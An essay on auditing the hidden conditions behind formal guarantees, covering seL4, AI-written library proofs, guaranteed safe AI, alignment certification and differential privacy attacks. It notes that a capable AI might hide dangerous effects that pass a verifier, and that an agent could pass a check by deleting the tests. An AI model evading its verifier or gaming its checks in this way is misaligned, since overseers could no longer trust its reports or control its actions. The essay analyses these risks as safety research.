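This list of assumptions has become shorter. The 2009 proof assumed that the compiler was correct, but on some processors an automatic tool now proves that the machine instructions match the source code. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* therefore says that users of those processors need not trust the compiler. People have reviewed the remaining low-level code by hand, but the developers acknowledge that it may still contain faults.

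### Attacks on processor timing

The proof that seL4 prevents information leaks covers storage channels inside the kernel, where one program leaves data that another can read. It doesn't cover timing channels, where a program learns a secret from how long something takes.

Sison (2026), in *Where are we with Time Protection?*, explains how memory creates these channels. A processor keeps recently used data in a cache, a small and fast memory that programs often share. An attack can work like this:

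1. The spying program fills the cache with its own data.
2. The target program runs. Which parts of the cache it uses depends on a secret, and its data pushes out some of the spy's.
3. The spy reads its own data again and times each read. A slow read shows which part of the cache the target used.

If the secret determines which of 64 parts the target uses, a single slow read reveals 6 bits of the secret. The spy never reads memory that belongs to the target, so the attack doesn't violate the kernel's memory protection.

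Spectre, a family of attacks made public in 2018, uses this kind of channel. The attacks make a processor start work that it later cancels. The processor discards the results, but the cache still shows which memory the work accessed.

None of this refuted the seL4 theorem, because the model behind it contains no clock. The developers say so openly, which makes this exception-barring. Monster-barring would be claiming that seL4 leaks no information and then defining "information" as whatever passes through storage. The exclusion matters because the project recommends seL4 for running critical programs alongside untrusted ones, and an attacker may need only an untrusted program that can measure time.

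Ge, Yarom and colleagues (2018), in *Time Protection*, argue that operating systems should prevent timing channels as they do memory violations. Their design separates or clears the hardware state that programs would otherwise share. They built it into seL4 and tested it on two kinds of processor. Researchers have since proved a version of time protection for a general model of an operating system. Extending the proof to seL4 has been harder, and in June 2026 Sison gave a talk on the obstacles, *Clearing roadblocks to Time Protection verification for seL4*.

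### Where verified systems fail

Bugs in verified systems tend to occur in the parts that the proof does not cover. In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three verified distributed systems, in which several computers cooperate over a network. They found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results. Eleven were in the unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk, three were in specifications, and two were in the verification tools. They found none in the protocols that the proofs covered.

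Three research prototypes are a small sample, and failing to find a bug doesn't show that there are none. Still, these results are what we should expect if proofs work as intended. The proofs seem to have removed the errors they addressed, and the remaining errors involved assumptions about the operating system, the network or what users wanted.

### Proofs for 123 libraries

Verification used to be too expensive for most software. The seL4 proof took about 20 person-years. In December 2025 Kleppmann predicted that AI would make proofs much cheaper, and within a year this had begun to happen. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that its model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a project with the company Theorem. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's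 No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

The team began with existing fuzz tests, which feed a library huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and watch for crashes. Each test includes a small program that passes an input to the library. For 239 of these programs, Claude proved that:

For every input under 64 megabytes, the program exits normally, with no crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion.

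The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so no amount of testing could cover them. The proofs are also too long for anyone to read, at about 180 million lines in total according to the Russian news site OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), and a billion according to Keles. Nobody needs to read them, because the checker in the proof assistant Rocq verifies them.

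The conditions differ in how much they exclude:

- **Input size.** An application can simply refuse larger files. If it does, the excluded case never arises.
- **A single thread.** Many applications run several threads, or strands of work, at the same time. Two threads might change the same piece of memory at once, which can't happen in the model. An attacker may be able to cause this by sending several requests together.
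- **The processor.** The proofs cover programs compiled for RISC-V processors. Compiling a library for another processor produces different instructions, which the proofs don't cover.
- **The operating system.** The proofs assume a model of how Linux behaves and a fixed amount of memory.
- **The entry point.** An application that calls other functions in the library, or calls the same ones in another order, may reach code that no proof covers.

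The restriction to RISC-V may not last. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof about an entire program running under Linux on a 64-bit x86 processor. Such processors are much more widely used than RISC-V ones but harder to model. Like the Anthropic project, this work verifies the compiled program, so nobody has to trust the compiler. Keles welcomes this but points out that the models of the processor and of Linux remain in the trusted base, and that both need checking.

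A failed proof attempt can reveal a bug, and OpenNET reports that Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. The proof then applies to the repaired code, so anyone still running the old version has no guarantee. Anthropic also published specifications for programs that Claude could not prove correct, so the 123 successes alone don't show what share of libraries this method works for.

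"No crash" is also a weak specification, since an image library that returned a blank picture for every file could satisfy it. Claude proved something stronger about the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression library, by showing that it follows the published standard for its data format, but few programs have a standard that precise.

Keles thinks weak specifications are more likely when proofs take little effort. When a proof took years, researchers risked their reputations on it, and other experts reviewed it and built on it, so readers could usually assume the property was worth proving. Keles guesses that AI may have multiplied the amount of "formally verified" software a thousandfold, far more than experts can review in this way. People should therefore say which properties they have verified, instead of calling the software verified.

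### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want similar guarantees for AI systems that affect the physical world. Their approach, guaranteed safe AI, replaces the model of the processor with a world model and "exits normally" with a specification of acceptable effects. The essay *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* explains that the AI system would only propose outputs, and a verifier would check each one against the specification before it took effect.

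This arrangement avoids the problem that nobody can read a large network. The verifier only has to analyse what the system proposes to do, which may be far simpler than the billions of parameters that produced it. The system doesn't have to be honest, as long as the specification and the world model are right. Because the assumptions are written down, companies or governments that distrust one another could each check them.

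Andrew Dickson objects that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of rules to turn into symbols. Even with complete rules, a verifier would need accurate data about the starting state of the world. The software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars had been formally verified, but this did not guarantee a successful landing, because a single defective transistor could have made it fail.

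Biology looks even harder. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using their approach to ensure that DNA synthesis machines don't make dangerous sequences. Predicting exactly what a new virus would do might require simulating several years in a human body, which has about 36 trillion cells. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell.

### Replies to the objection

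Defenders of guaranteed safe AI reply that a world model can be sound without being exact. In the essay's example, a model might give only an upper limit of 50 degrees for a temperature. If the equipment is safe up to 60 degrees, that limit is enough for a proof, and nobody has to predict the temperature or measure the starting state precisely.

This answers Dickson's point about exact prediction, but a sound model can be too vague to use. If the equipment is safe only up to 45 degrees, the same model can't prove that the equipment will stay safe. For DNA, a model that accounted for how little we know about new sequences might have to reject almost all of them. Interval bound propagation has the same weakness.

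The defenders also recommend narrower uses, such as aircraft, railways and self-driving cars, where engineers already have good models. They propose two safeguards in case the model is wrong. A run-time monitor compares what happens with what the model predicted, and switches to a cautious backup system if the two differ. The guarantee can also be limited to a short period, after which the system shuts down unless it passes verification again.

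One design, called black-box simplex, shows how short guarantees can add up to a long one. An advanced controller normally runs the system, while a simpler one stands by. A state is recoverable if the backup could keep the system safe from there. In simplified form, the rule is:

1. Start in a recoverable state.
2. Let the advanced controller take its next action only if every state that could result, according to the model, is recoverable.
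3. Otherwise, hand control to the backup.

By induction, the system never enters an unrecoverable state, however long it runs, even though the verifier checks only a step or two ahead. Suppose a car travelling at 20 metres per second can brake at 5 metres per second squared, and so needs 40 metres to stop. If an obstacle is 42 metres away, the advanced controller may hold that speed for another tenth of a second, covering 2 metres, before the backup has to brake.

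The argument fails if the model is wrong about the brakes. On ice, the car might slow at only 1 metre per second squared and need 200 metres to stop. A monitor that detected this when the car began to brake would be too late. Run-time checks therefore help only if they detect the difference between the model and the real conditions while the system can still recover.

The design also needs a backup that works. Aircraft and cars often have one, but no backup can withdraw instructions for making a weapon once an AI system has published them. This is another example of a trap, and the method handles traps only if the model identifies every one in advance.

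The essay also lists the criticism that a very capable AI might hide dangerous effects in outputs that pass the verifier. A sound proof rules out an effect if the specification forbids it and the world model represents it. The proof doesn't protect against other effects, and a system trained to get its proposals approved might learn to find them. The defenders' replies about uncertainty work best when the gaps in the model are unrelated to what the AI is trying to do.

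By late 2026, the library proofs had supported one of the defenders' main predictions, that AI would make formal verification much easier. They provide less evidence about world models. Engineers design a processor to follow a manual that describes each instruction, but nobody designed cells or societies that way, so faster proof-writing doesn't remove Dickson's objection for the uses that worried him most. The objection is much weaker for machines in controlled settings, where a rough but sound model may be good enough.

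### Is a certificate of alignment impossible?

Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, goes further than Dickson and argues that certifying alignment over unbounded inputs is mathematically impossible. The argument concerns three properties that a verifier might have:

- **Soundness:** it never certifies a misaligned system.
- **Completeness:** it certifies every aligned system.
- **Tractability:** its running time is polynomial in the number of parameters.

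Agarwal concludes that no verifier can have all three, and gives two theorems that are meant to be independent reasons for this.

The first theorem concerns computation. Checking even simple properties of standard networks is NP-complete, so unless P = NP, which most experts doubt, no tractable method always gives the right answer. For systems that can carry out any computation, Agarwal uses Rice's theorem, which states that no program can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. Agarwal acknowledges that this second result doesn't apply to deployed language models, because their context windows and precision are finite.

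These results are well established, but they concern a verifier that must handle every system. Compare two claims:

- For every tractable, sound verifier, there is an aligned system that it fails to certify.
- There is an aligned system that every tractable, sound verifier fails to certify.

Agarwal's argument supports only the first. Rice's theorem applies to operating-system kernels as much as to AI systems, yet the seL4 kernel has a correctness proof, partly because its developers designed it to be easy to verify. Giving up completeness means rejecting some safe systems, which may be wasteful but isn't dangerous.

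The second theorem concerns tractable verifiers, which can test only finitely many inputs. An aligned system and a misaligned one might give the same outputs on all of those inputs. A sound verifier must then reject both, so it isn't complete.

This proof relies on an unstated assumption that the verifier sees only the system's outputs, not its parameters. In Agarwal's own example, a system receives a number x between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if x is greater than its single parameter θ. The system counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Systems with θ = 0.04 and θ = 0.06 behave identically unless x lies roughly between those values, so a verifier that tests only inputs outside that range can't tell them apart. But a verifier that reads θ can compare it with 0.05 and always be right.

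Even testing does better than the theorem suggests. A single test at x = 0.05 classifies every system correctly except the one with θ exactly equal to 0.05. Agarwal also proves that any verifier using n tests can miss all the aligned systems in an interval of length at least 1/(2(n + 1)), which is 0.05 for nine tests. But that proof places the boundary between aligned and misaligned after the verifier has chosen its tests. A verifier that knows the definition of alignment in advance can test at the boundary.

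Agarwal maintains that the second barrier would remain even if P = NP. This claim also depends on the hidden lemma, because if P = NP, a program that read the parameters could check many properties of a network quickly. Lemma-incorporation would restrict the second theorem to verifiers that only run tests. The theorem would then be a reasonable statement about testing, but it would not limit proofs. A proof can cover infinitely many inputs without trying any of them, as when we prove that x² + 1 is positive for every real number x.

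In an experiment meant to confirm the theory, Agarwal trained a network with 32 hidden neurons to output at least 0.5 everywhere in a small square. Interval bound propagation certified regions covering up to 49 per cent of the square, but not the whole square. This doesn't show that certification is impossible, because the square is bounded and an exact method could probably handle such a small network. The network also may not have had the property, since it was right on only 95 per cent of a grid of test points.

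Restricted systems can therefore fall outside both theorems. Developers can limit the inputs, build the system so that a verifier can analyse it, or accept that the verifier will reject some safe designs. Agarwal agrees that certification is possible on bounded sets of inputs, but warns that ensuring such a set covers real use may be harder than the verification.

The theorems also assume a mathematical definition of alignment, which nobody has. Keles suggests that software gets harder to specify the closer it is to its users. It is fairly clear what a database should do, but there is no formula for a good user interface. An AI assistant that people talk to all day is closer to a user interface than to a database, although some of its properties, such as never sending a payment without approval, are precise enough to verify.

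## How to audit a guarantee for excluded cases

Even a property precise enough to verify can depend on conditions that nobody checks. The procedure below is a way to find them. It adapts Lakatos's stages of proofs and refutations to systems that people rely on. It is this reference's synthesis, not an established standard.

1. Write out the theorem in full, with every "for every", "there is" and "with probability" in the right order.
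2. List every condition and note where it appears: in the theorem, in a definition, only in the proof, or nowhere.
3. Drop one condition at a time and try to build a case that makes the conclusion false.
4. For each such case, ask whether chance, training or an adversary could produce it.
5. Ask whether anyone can check the condition while the system is in use.
6. Restate the claim with the condition included.
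7. Recheck everything that relied on the old claim.

Which of a safety guarantee's exclusions matter depends largely on who could produce the excluded cases. Lakatos did not need to ask who could produce a counterexample to Euler's formula, because a polyhedron that breaks the formula harms nobody.

The restated claim must also use words in their usual sense. If an auditor finds that a "private" system exposes people's records and the developer responds by redefining "private", the developer is monster-barring and has not made the records any safer.

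### Conditions that nothing ever meets

Hardware engineers have automated one part of such an audit, the search for vacuous guarantees. They use model checkers, which are programs that test whether a property holds in every situation a chip design can reach. *LASA* (2025) gives an example that amounts to this:

Whenever a component sends a request, it eventually receives a grant.

If a mistake in the design stops components from ever sending requests, the property holds and the model checker reports success.

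Beer and colleagues at IBM's research laboratory in Haifa drew attention to this problem in 1997. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) quotes their finding that typically 20 per cent of specifications passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new design. These passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the environment. The figure comes from one laboratory's first attempts, so it is weak evidence of the rate elsewhere, but the mistake was clearly common among professionals.

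A property can pass only because its condition never occurs. To detect this, a tool can replace the property's conclusion with something impossible and run the check again. For example, "Whenever a component sends a request, 1 equals 2" can pass only if no component ever sends a request.

According to *Bounded Loops* (2026), this check is now standard in commercial model checkers, but nothing equivalent exists for the commands and test suites that developers use to check AI agents' work. An agent could satisfy the rule "no test may fail" by deleting the tests.

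Vacuity detection catches only a narrow class of problems. For example, a chip that never sends a request trivially satisfies the property "every request is acknowledged". A vacuity checker detects this by testing an altered property, "no request is ever sent", which also holds. But if the chip sends one request when it starts up and none afterwards, the altered property fails, and the checker treats the original as meaningful even though it applies to only one request.

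### Proofs of the wrong statement

Proof assistants can expose a faulty step as well as an unstated assumption. *Optimal bounds for an Erdős problem on matching integers to distinct multiples* (2026) describes a proof that ChatGPT drafted and Aristotle, an AI prover from the company Harmonic, formalised in Lean. The argument needed a rule that always gives different inputs different outputs. ChatGPT's rule sometimes gave two inputs the same output, so Aristotle replaced it with one that worked. The mathematicians noticed the gap only after the formal proof was complete, and had to translate the Lean code into ordinary language to learn how Aristotle had fixed it.

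They don't catch wrongly formalised statements, such as those Ammanamanchi and colleagues found in collections of Lean problems. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) presents a collection of 7,559 mathematical statements in Lean, whose maintainers have corrected 291 that did not match their intended meaning. At least 83 per cent of these errors arose in translating the original text into Lean. In the rest, the original text omitted a detail that experts take for granted, or was itself wrong. The maintainers regularly run AI provers on the collection, and when they inspect the resulting proofs and disproofs, they mostly find faulty statements.

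Some flaws are harmless. In 2025 Boris Alexeev used Aristotle to prove a formal version of Erdős Problem 124. The statement contained an unintended extra hypothesis, but the proof never used it. An auditor can test for this by deleting the hypothesis and rerunning the checker.

In other cases the original question is unclear. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes a proof by Aristotle that Kevin Barreto announced in January 2026. The proof settled only one reading of the problem's vague wording. Forum participants then identified the reading they thought Erdős had intended, and AI systems solved that version too.

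Problem 978 asked whether a polynomial f of degree k takes infinitely many values that are not divisible by the (k − 2)th power of any prime. Attempts to formalise the question showed that it needed several more conditions. One is that no (k − 2)th power of a prime divides every value of f, since otherwise no value could qualify. Whoever wrote the question presumably thought this too obvious to mention.

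*LeanMarathon* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind graded 200 candidate solutions to Erdős problems and found only 6.5 per cent "meaningfully correct". It presents a complete Lean proof as the remedy. Lean would reject the invalid arguments, but it would accept a valid answer to a misread question. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) also points out this limit.

One safeguard is to write the statement before anyone has a proof. When mathematicians announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem about polynomials, a collection of formal statements already included the conjecture, so nobody could have adjusted its wording to suit the result. More than a third of the collection consists of supporting statements, many of them simple facts that should follow if the definitions are right.

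### Searching for counterexamples and recording doubts

AI systems can also help find counterexamples. Campos and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to brainstorm, test ideas and write first drafts of the proofs behind their measurability counterexample, and then revised the output themselves. A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret, because the tool may be bad at finding that kind of case. Auditors could test for this by planting known flaws and counting how many the tool finds.

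A safety case can include the results in a list of defeaters, which are reasons why an argument might fail. Some defeaters cast doubt on a premise, for example "the sensor may freeze in winter". Others cast doubt on the link between evidence and conclusion, for example "the tests covered only summer". The team writing the safety case then answers each defeater with evidence, changes the system or leaves the doubt open. An open defeater is useful because a regulator can see it, whereas people outside the research team may never see a condition in a footnote of the original proof.

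### What differential privacy promises

Differential privacy is a good subject for a full audit because it has an exact definition, real adversaries and several documented failures. It limits how much a published result, such as a statistic or a trained model, can reveal about any one person in a dataset.

Call two datasets adjacent if they differ in one record. A randomised procedure M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every adjacent pair D and D′ and every set A of possible outputs,

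Pr[M(D) ∈ A] ≤ e^ε Pr[M(D′) ∈ A] + δ

Smaller values of ε and δ mean more privacy. If δ = 0, including a person's record makes any output at most about 1.23 times as likely when ε = 0.21, 2.7 times when ε = 1, and 60,000 times when ε = 11.

The simplest example is a hospital that publishes the number of patients with some disease. It adds random noise x with probability density (ε/2)e^(−ε|x|), known as Laplace noise. Suppose the true count is 100 with a certain patient and 99 without. For any published number z, the ratio of the two densities is

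e^(ε(|z − 99| − |z − 100|))

The distances from z to 99 and to 100 differ by at most 1, so the ratio is at most e^ε. This proves the guarantee with δ = 0.

The definition of (ε, δ)-differential privacy is unusually broad. It covers every pair of adjacent datasets and every set of outputs, so an adversary gains nothing by choosing them. But δ leaves some disclosures outside the guarantee. A procedure that independently publishes each record with probability δ, and otherwise reveals nothing, satisfies the definition with ε = 0. With 60,000 records and δ = 0.00001, it has about a 45 per cent chance of exposing at least one person's record.

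### The conditions for a trained model

The usual way to train a model privately is called DP-SGD. It repeats these steps:

1. Pick a random batch of training examples.
2. For each example, calculate the gradient, which describes how changes to the model's parameters would affect its error on that example. If the gradient is longer than a limit C, shorten it to C.
3. Add up the gradients, and add normally distributed noise with standard deviation σC.
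4. Use the noisy total to update the parameters.

One example can change the total by at most C, and the noise partly hides a change of that size. The proof combines the possible leakage from all the steps into a single ε and δ.

| Condition | Where it appears | How to check it in use |
|---|---|---|
| The datasets differ in one record | Definition of "adjacent" | Count the records each person supplied |
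| No example changes the total by more than C | Algorithm | Measure the change on test datasets |
| Every input is an ordinary number | Usually nowhere | Reject infinite and undefined values |
| The noise has exactly the stated distribution | Proof | Inspect how the program generates it |
| Each example joins each batch independently | Proof | Inspect how the program forms batches |
| The program follows the algorithm | Usually nowhere | Try to tell trained models apart |

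Differential privacy may be defined for one record rather than one person, a condition that is easy to overlook. If one person supplied ten photographs, and ε is 1 for each photograph with δ = 0, the guarantee for that person has ε = 10, which lets the probability of an output change by a factor of up to about 22,000. A company that uses a per-photograph guarantee to promise protection for "individuals" has left out the users who supplied the most photographs.

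"Differ in one record" can mean adding or removing a record, or replacing one with another. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (Cebere, Erb and colleagues, 2026) found that Opacus, a popular library, treated the dataset's size as public. This is reasonable if adjacent datasets have the same size, but Opacus's privacy analysis assumed that their sizes could differ.

### Rounding attacks on the noise

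The proof for Laplace noise assumes real numbers. In *On Significance of the Least Significant Bits For Differential Privacy*, Mironov (2012) dropped this assumption and found that all four publicly available general-purpose systems were vulnerable to attack.

A computer typically makes Laplace noise by taking the logarithm of a random number and scaling it. Rounding makes the results skip some floating-point values. Adding the true answer shifts these gaps, so different answers leave different gaps. In one of Mironov's examples, the true answer is either 0 or 1. Of two neighbouring floating-point numbers just above 1.5, the program can output one only if the answer is 1 and the other only if it is 0. Anyone who sees either output knows the answer. The probability ratio in the definition then has a zero denominator, so no finite ε bounds it.

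More noise doesn't help. When the true count is 100 or 101 and the noise averages about a million in size, a single output still rules out one of the two counts almost 40 per cent of the time, even though ε should be one in a million, which is almost perfect privacy.

Mironov used this to reconstruct a database of 18,000 records in fewer than 1,000 queries, with a total ε supposedly below one millionth. The attacker asks how many records begin with each possible character. Each answer rules out about 40 per cent of the wrong counts. If the answers do this independently, then after 20 answers, less than one wrong count out of 18,000 remains on average. The attacker then repeats the process for the second character and each one after it. This requires only permission to ask ordinary questions, not access to the program's internals.

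An obvious repair is to round the noise to a coarser grid before adding it. This works if the two true answers are 0 and 1, but if they differ by half a grid step, the possible outputs don't overlap at all and one query reveals everything. Mironov's own repair, the snapping mechanism, rounds after adding the noise, so that every dataset has the same set of possible outputs. The proof gives a privacy level of

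ε(1 + 2⁻⁴⁹B)

where answers lie between −B and B, and one person can change the answer by at most 1. For B = 1 million, this is about two billionths above ε. This is lemma-incorporation, because rounding now has its own term in the theorem.

Jin, McMurtry and colleagues (2021), in *Are We There Yet?*, extended the attack to normally distributed noise, including the noise used to protect trained models. *Precision-based attacks and interval refining* (2022) described new attacks on existing libraries, although developers had already devised several defences. *Optimal Pure Differentially Private Sparse Histograms in Deterministic Linear Time* (2025) mentions another repair, drawing noise from a discrete distribution, such as one over the whole numbers. This avoids the rounding problem but doesn't prevent timing attacks.

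Susag and Hsu automated this part of the audit in *Verifying ε-Differential Privacy Bit by Bit* (November 2026). Their tool calculates the exact probability of every output of a program. It found counterexamples for textbook Laplace noise in under a minute and verified the snapping mechanism in every setting they tried.

The quantifiers need checking again here because the definition covers every adjacent pair, but the reported runs compared only the true answers 0 and 1, in a 16-bit number format. The theorem as printed also requires B to be greater than ε, which two of the three tested settings violate. Mironov's original has 1/ε instead of ε, so this is probably a slip. An auditor can find such slips by copying out the conditions and checking them one by one.

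### The difference between sampling and shuffling

The standard privacy proof for DP-SGD assumes Poisson sampling, in which each example joins each batch independently with some fixed probability. Most programs instead shuffle the dataset and cut it into batches of equal size, which is faster. Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024), in *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?*, trace the mismatch to the 2016 paper that introduced the method, in which Abadi and colleagues stated that practical programs shuffle but assumed independent sampling "for ease of analysis".

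With 10,000 batches, Poisson sampling and shuffling both use each example once on average. But shuffling always uses it exactly once, while Poisson sampling has a 37 per cent chance of never using it. Shuffling also makes the batches dependent, so an attacker who can tell that a person's record is missing from one batch learns that it is more likely to be in each of the others. Poisson sampling draws each batch independently, so the attacker would learn nothing about the others.

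Chua and colleagues calculated the effect for 10,000 steps and δ = 10⁻⁶:

| Noise level σ | ε with Poisson sampling | ε with shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Below 1.96 | Above 10.99 |
| 1.3 | Below 0.031 | Above 0.26 |

In the first row, the factor e^ε rises from about 7 to almost 60,000. These values describe the worst case, which a real attacker might not be able to reach. Annamalai, Balle and colleagues (2024), in *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle*, therefore estimated ε by attacking trained models. For a small image classifier with a claimed ε of 1, they measured at least 3.46 with batches of 100 examples. With batches of 1,000, they measured 0.96, which does not violate the claim. Many of the gaps appeared only with small batches and attackers who could insert specially designed gradients.

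The evidence that large batches make the exclusion harmless covers only the attacks that the researchers tried. They also point out that differential privacy is supposed to hold for every setting and against the strongest attacker, which is why people choose it over weaker protections.

They found still larger gaps with careless shuffling. In one variant, the program forms the batches first and then shuffles only their order. The true ε was then at least 1 when the claimed ε was 0.1. This variant and a similar one appeared in 2.6 per cent of the public code repositories they examined. Those repositories were for non-private training, but developers often build private training on top of such code.

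Developers can fix this in two ways. They can make the condition true by using Poisson sampling, and Chua, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable DP-SGD*, show how to do this on large datasets with many machines working in parallel. Or they can keep shuffling and report a guarantee that covers it. Shuffling is never less private than going through the data in a fixed order, for which the first row of the table would give an ε of about 11, a valid but weak guarantee. *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (2026) still describes shuffling as the method that practical programs use.

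### Testing whether the program keeps its promise

The definition also gives auditors a way to refute a published value of ε. Suppose an attacker tries to guess whether a model's training data included a certain example. Let A be the set of models for which the attacker guesses yes. Then Pr[M(D) ∈ A] is the rate of correct yes guesses when the example is in the data, and Pr[M(D′) ∈ A] is the rate of false alarms when it isn't. The definition therefore requires

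(rate of correct yes guesses − δ) / (rate of false alarms) ≤ e^ε

An attack that beats this limit proves that ε is higher than claimed.

In *Debugging Differential Privacy* (2022), Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues tested backpropagation clipping, a method whose published code was supposed to train a digit classifier with ε = 0.21 and δ = 10⁻⁵. They made a second version of a standard set of 60,000 handwritten digits by adding one image that they had mislabelled and marked with a small checkerboard. They trained 100,000 models on each version. For each model, they guessed that the extra image had been in the training data if the model's error on it was below a threshold chosen using separate models.

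The false-alarm rate was 174 in 100,000. If the claim had been true, there would have been at most about 216 correct guesses, but there were 4,922. After allowing for sampling error, the researchers concluded that ε was above 2.79, with a chance of error below one in ten billion. They noted that 1,000 models, or about eight hours on one graphics processor, would have been enough to reject the published value with 99 per cent confidence.

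The cause was dividing by the batch size, 4,096, twice. The training program averaged the error over the batch, which divided each example's contribution by 4,096 before clipping. The code that set the noise then divided by 4,096 again, which made the noise far too small. Tramèr and colleagues knew of two earlier programs with very similar mistakes. They suggest a simple check that the length of the combined gradient doesn't exceed the batch size times the most that one example is supposed to contribute, which would have caught this mistake.

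One of the two datasets was a standard research collection, and the other had a single odd image added, so this failure did not require a strange dataset.

Cebere and colleagues developed a test that also helps locate the fault. Their tool runs a program on two adjacent datasets with the same random numbers and compares what happens inside the program. They found 13 violations in 12 open-source libraries. One program limited extreme values in a copy of the data, but then did its calculation on the original. Some libraries also mishandled NaN ("not a number"), the value a computer stores for an undefined result such as 0/0. A rule such as "if x is greater than 100, replace it with 100" lets NaN through, because every such comparison with NaN is false. A missing measurement could introduce a NaN by accident, and an attacker could submit one on purpose.

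The tool can prove that a program is wrong, but a passed test shows only that the tool found no fault in the parts of the program it checked, on the datasets it tried.

### Restating the claim and rechecking what relied on it

After this audit, "the model is differentially private" becomes something like:

This version of the program satisfies differential privacy with the stated ε and δ for every two datasets that differ in one record, provided that it samples batches independently, generates noise by a method whose proof allows for rounding, and rejects undefined inputs.

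The new claim is longer but describes something an engineer can inspect. It also shows what a library update could break.

Rechecking matters more for differential privacy than for most guarantees, because other results can build on each one. Anything calculated from a private output, without going back to the data, is private to the same degree, so an error in the original ε carries over to every later product. People can also add up the ε of several releases to track a total privacy budget. If someone published the classifier's results alongside another release with ε = 0.5, the total would appear to be 0.71, but the true value would be at least 2.79.

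Comparisons between methods also need rechecking. Backpropagation clipping had appeared to beat the best existing methods by a factor of 30, but its accuracy fell significantly with the correct amount of noise.

### Would the procedure have found these failures?

Researchers had already found every failure in this audit, so it illustrates the procedure but doesn't test it. A fair test would give the steps to auditors who don't know what is wrong with a system and compare their findings with those of auditors who work without the steps.

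The procedure would have worked best for the sampling condition. Abadi and colleagues stated it plainly, and anyone who listed the conditions and then read the code would have seen the mismatch. The rounding condition is harder to catch because the proof never mentions it. An auditor would have had to ask what kind of numbers the program uses, and apparently few people did in the six years between the proof for Laplace noise and Mironov's attack. Someone had to test the finished program to find the misplaced factor of 4,096, because reading the theorem would not have revealed it.

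### Why no list of conditions is complete

A sceptic could object that the procedure fails where it matters most, because hidden lemmas are assumptions nobody thought to list, and no auditor can prove that a list is complete. Lean can report every assumption inside a formal proof, but the link between the proof and the world depends on an open-ended set of things, including the processor, the power supply, the people who enter the data and anything else an attacker might use. A long list may even do harm, because someone who has checked 20 conditions could feel safe without having considered the one that fails.

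The history supports this objection. New attacks followed the defences against Mironov's attack, much as another exception followed each list of exceptions to Euler's formula. adamShimi lists six assumptions that AI alignment researchers should question, such as that a problem stays within known bounds or that a system can be studied in isolation, but calls the list provisional and mentions splitting one item into two while writing the essay. Near, Darais and Lefkovitz (2025) provide an official list of "privacy hazards" for the US standards agency NIST in *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*. Auditors are better off starting with this list than with no list, but the same objection applies.

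Testing the whole system can catch failures that nobody listed, so it partly makes up for an incomplete list. Tramèr and colleagues refuted the published ε before they knew which condition had failed, and their test could have detected any fault that made the two groups of models differ enough. But the test covered only one pair of datasets and one way of guessing, so an audit also needs a list to direct attention to cases that a test would miss. Even an audit that uses both can't assure a developer that no failures remain.

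### When a theorem with false conditions is still good evidence

Rejecting every theorem whose conditions aren't exactly true would be a mistake. Newton's laws are only approximately true, but engineers rightly trust bridges designed with them. For a car crossing one at 30 metres per second, the correction from relativity is about five parts in a thousand trillion. A proof that a machine is safe under Newtonian physics would be strong evidence that the real machine is safe, unless its safety depended on effects that Newton's laws leave out.

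A theorem can also turn a hard question into an easier one. If condition C guarantees safety, then

Pr(safe) = Pr(C) + Pr(not C) × Pr(safe if not C)

Suppose a theorem guarantees safety when condition C holds. If we are 95 per cent sure of C, and would give the system a 50 per cent chance of being safe without it, the probability of safety is 97.5 per cent. The theorem helps as long as we can judge C more confidently than we could judge safety directly. We often can, because it is easier to inspect how a program forms its batches than to guess how much a billion parameters reveal about one person. But the calculation assumes that Pr(C) stays the same. If an attacker can make C false, we can't rely much on a 95 per cent estimate based on ordinary use.

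A small violation of a guarantee's conditions can cause a large failure. In Mironov's attack, rounding errors in the sixteenth decimal place turned almost perfect privacy into none, because differential privacy compares the probabilities of individual outputs and a tiny shift can make an output impossible. Shuffling departs only slightly from independent sampling, yet it can raise ε from 2 to 11. With the snapping mechanism, by contrast, rounding changes ε by a few billionths.

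An auditor should ask how quickly a guarantee weakens as one of its conditions starts to fail. The most useful theorems include a term that grows with the size of the violation, as in the snapping mechanism's formula or Murray's bound for rounded networks. For other theorems, someone has to derive or measure the effect separately. Until then, the fact that a condition is approximately true is no reason to rely on the guarantee.
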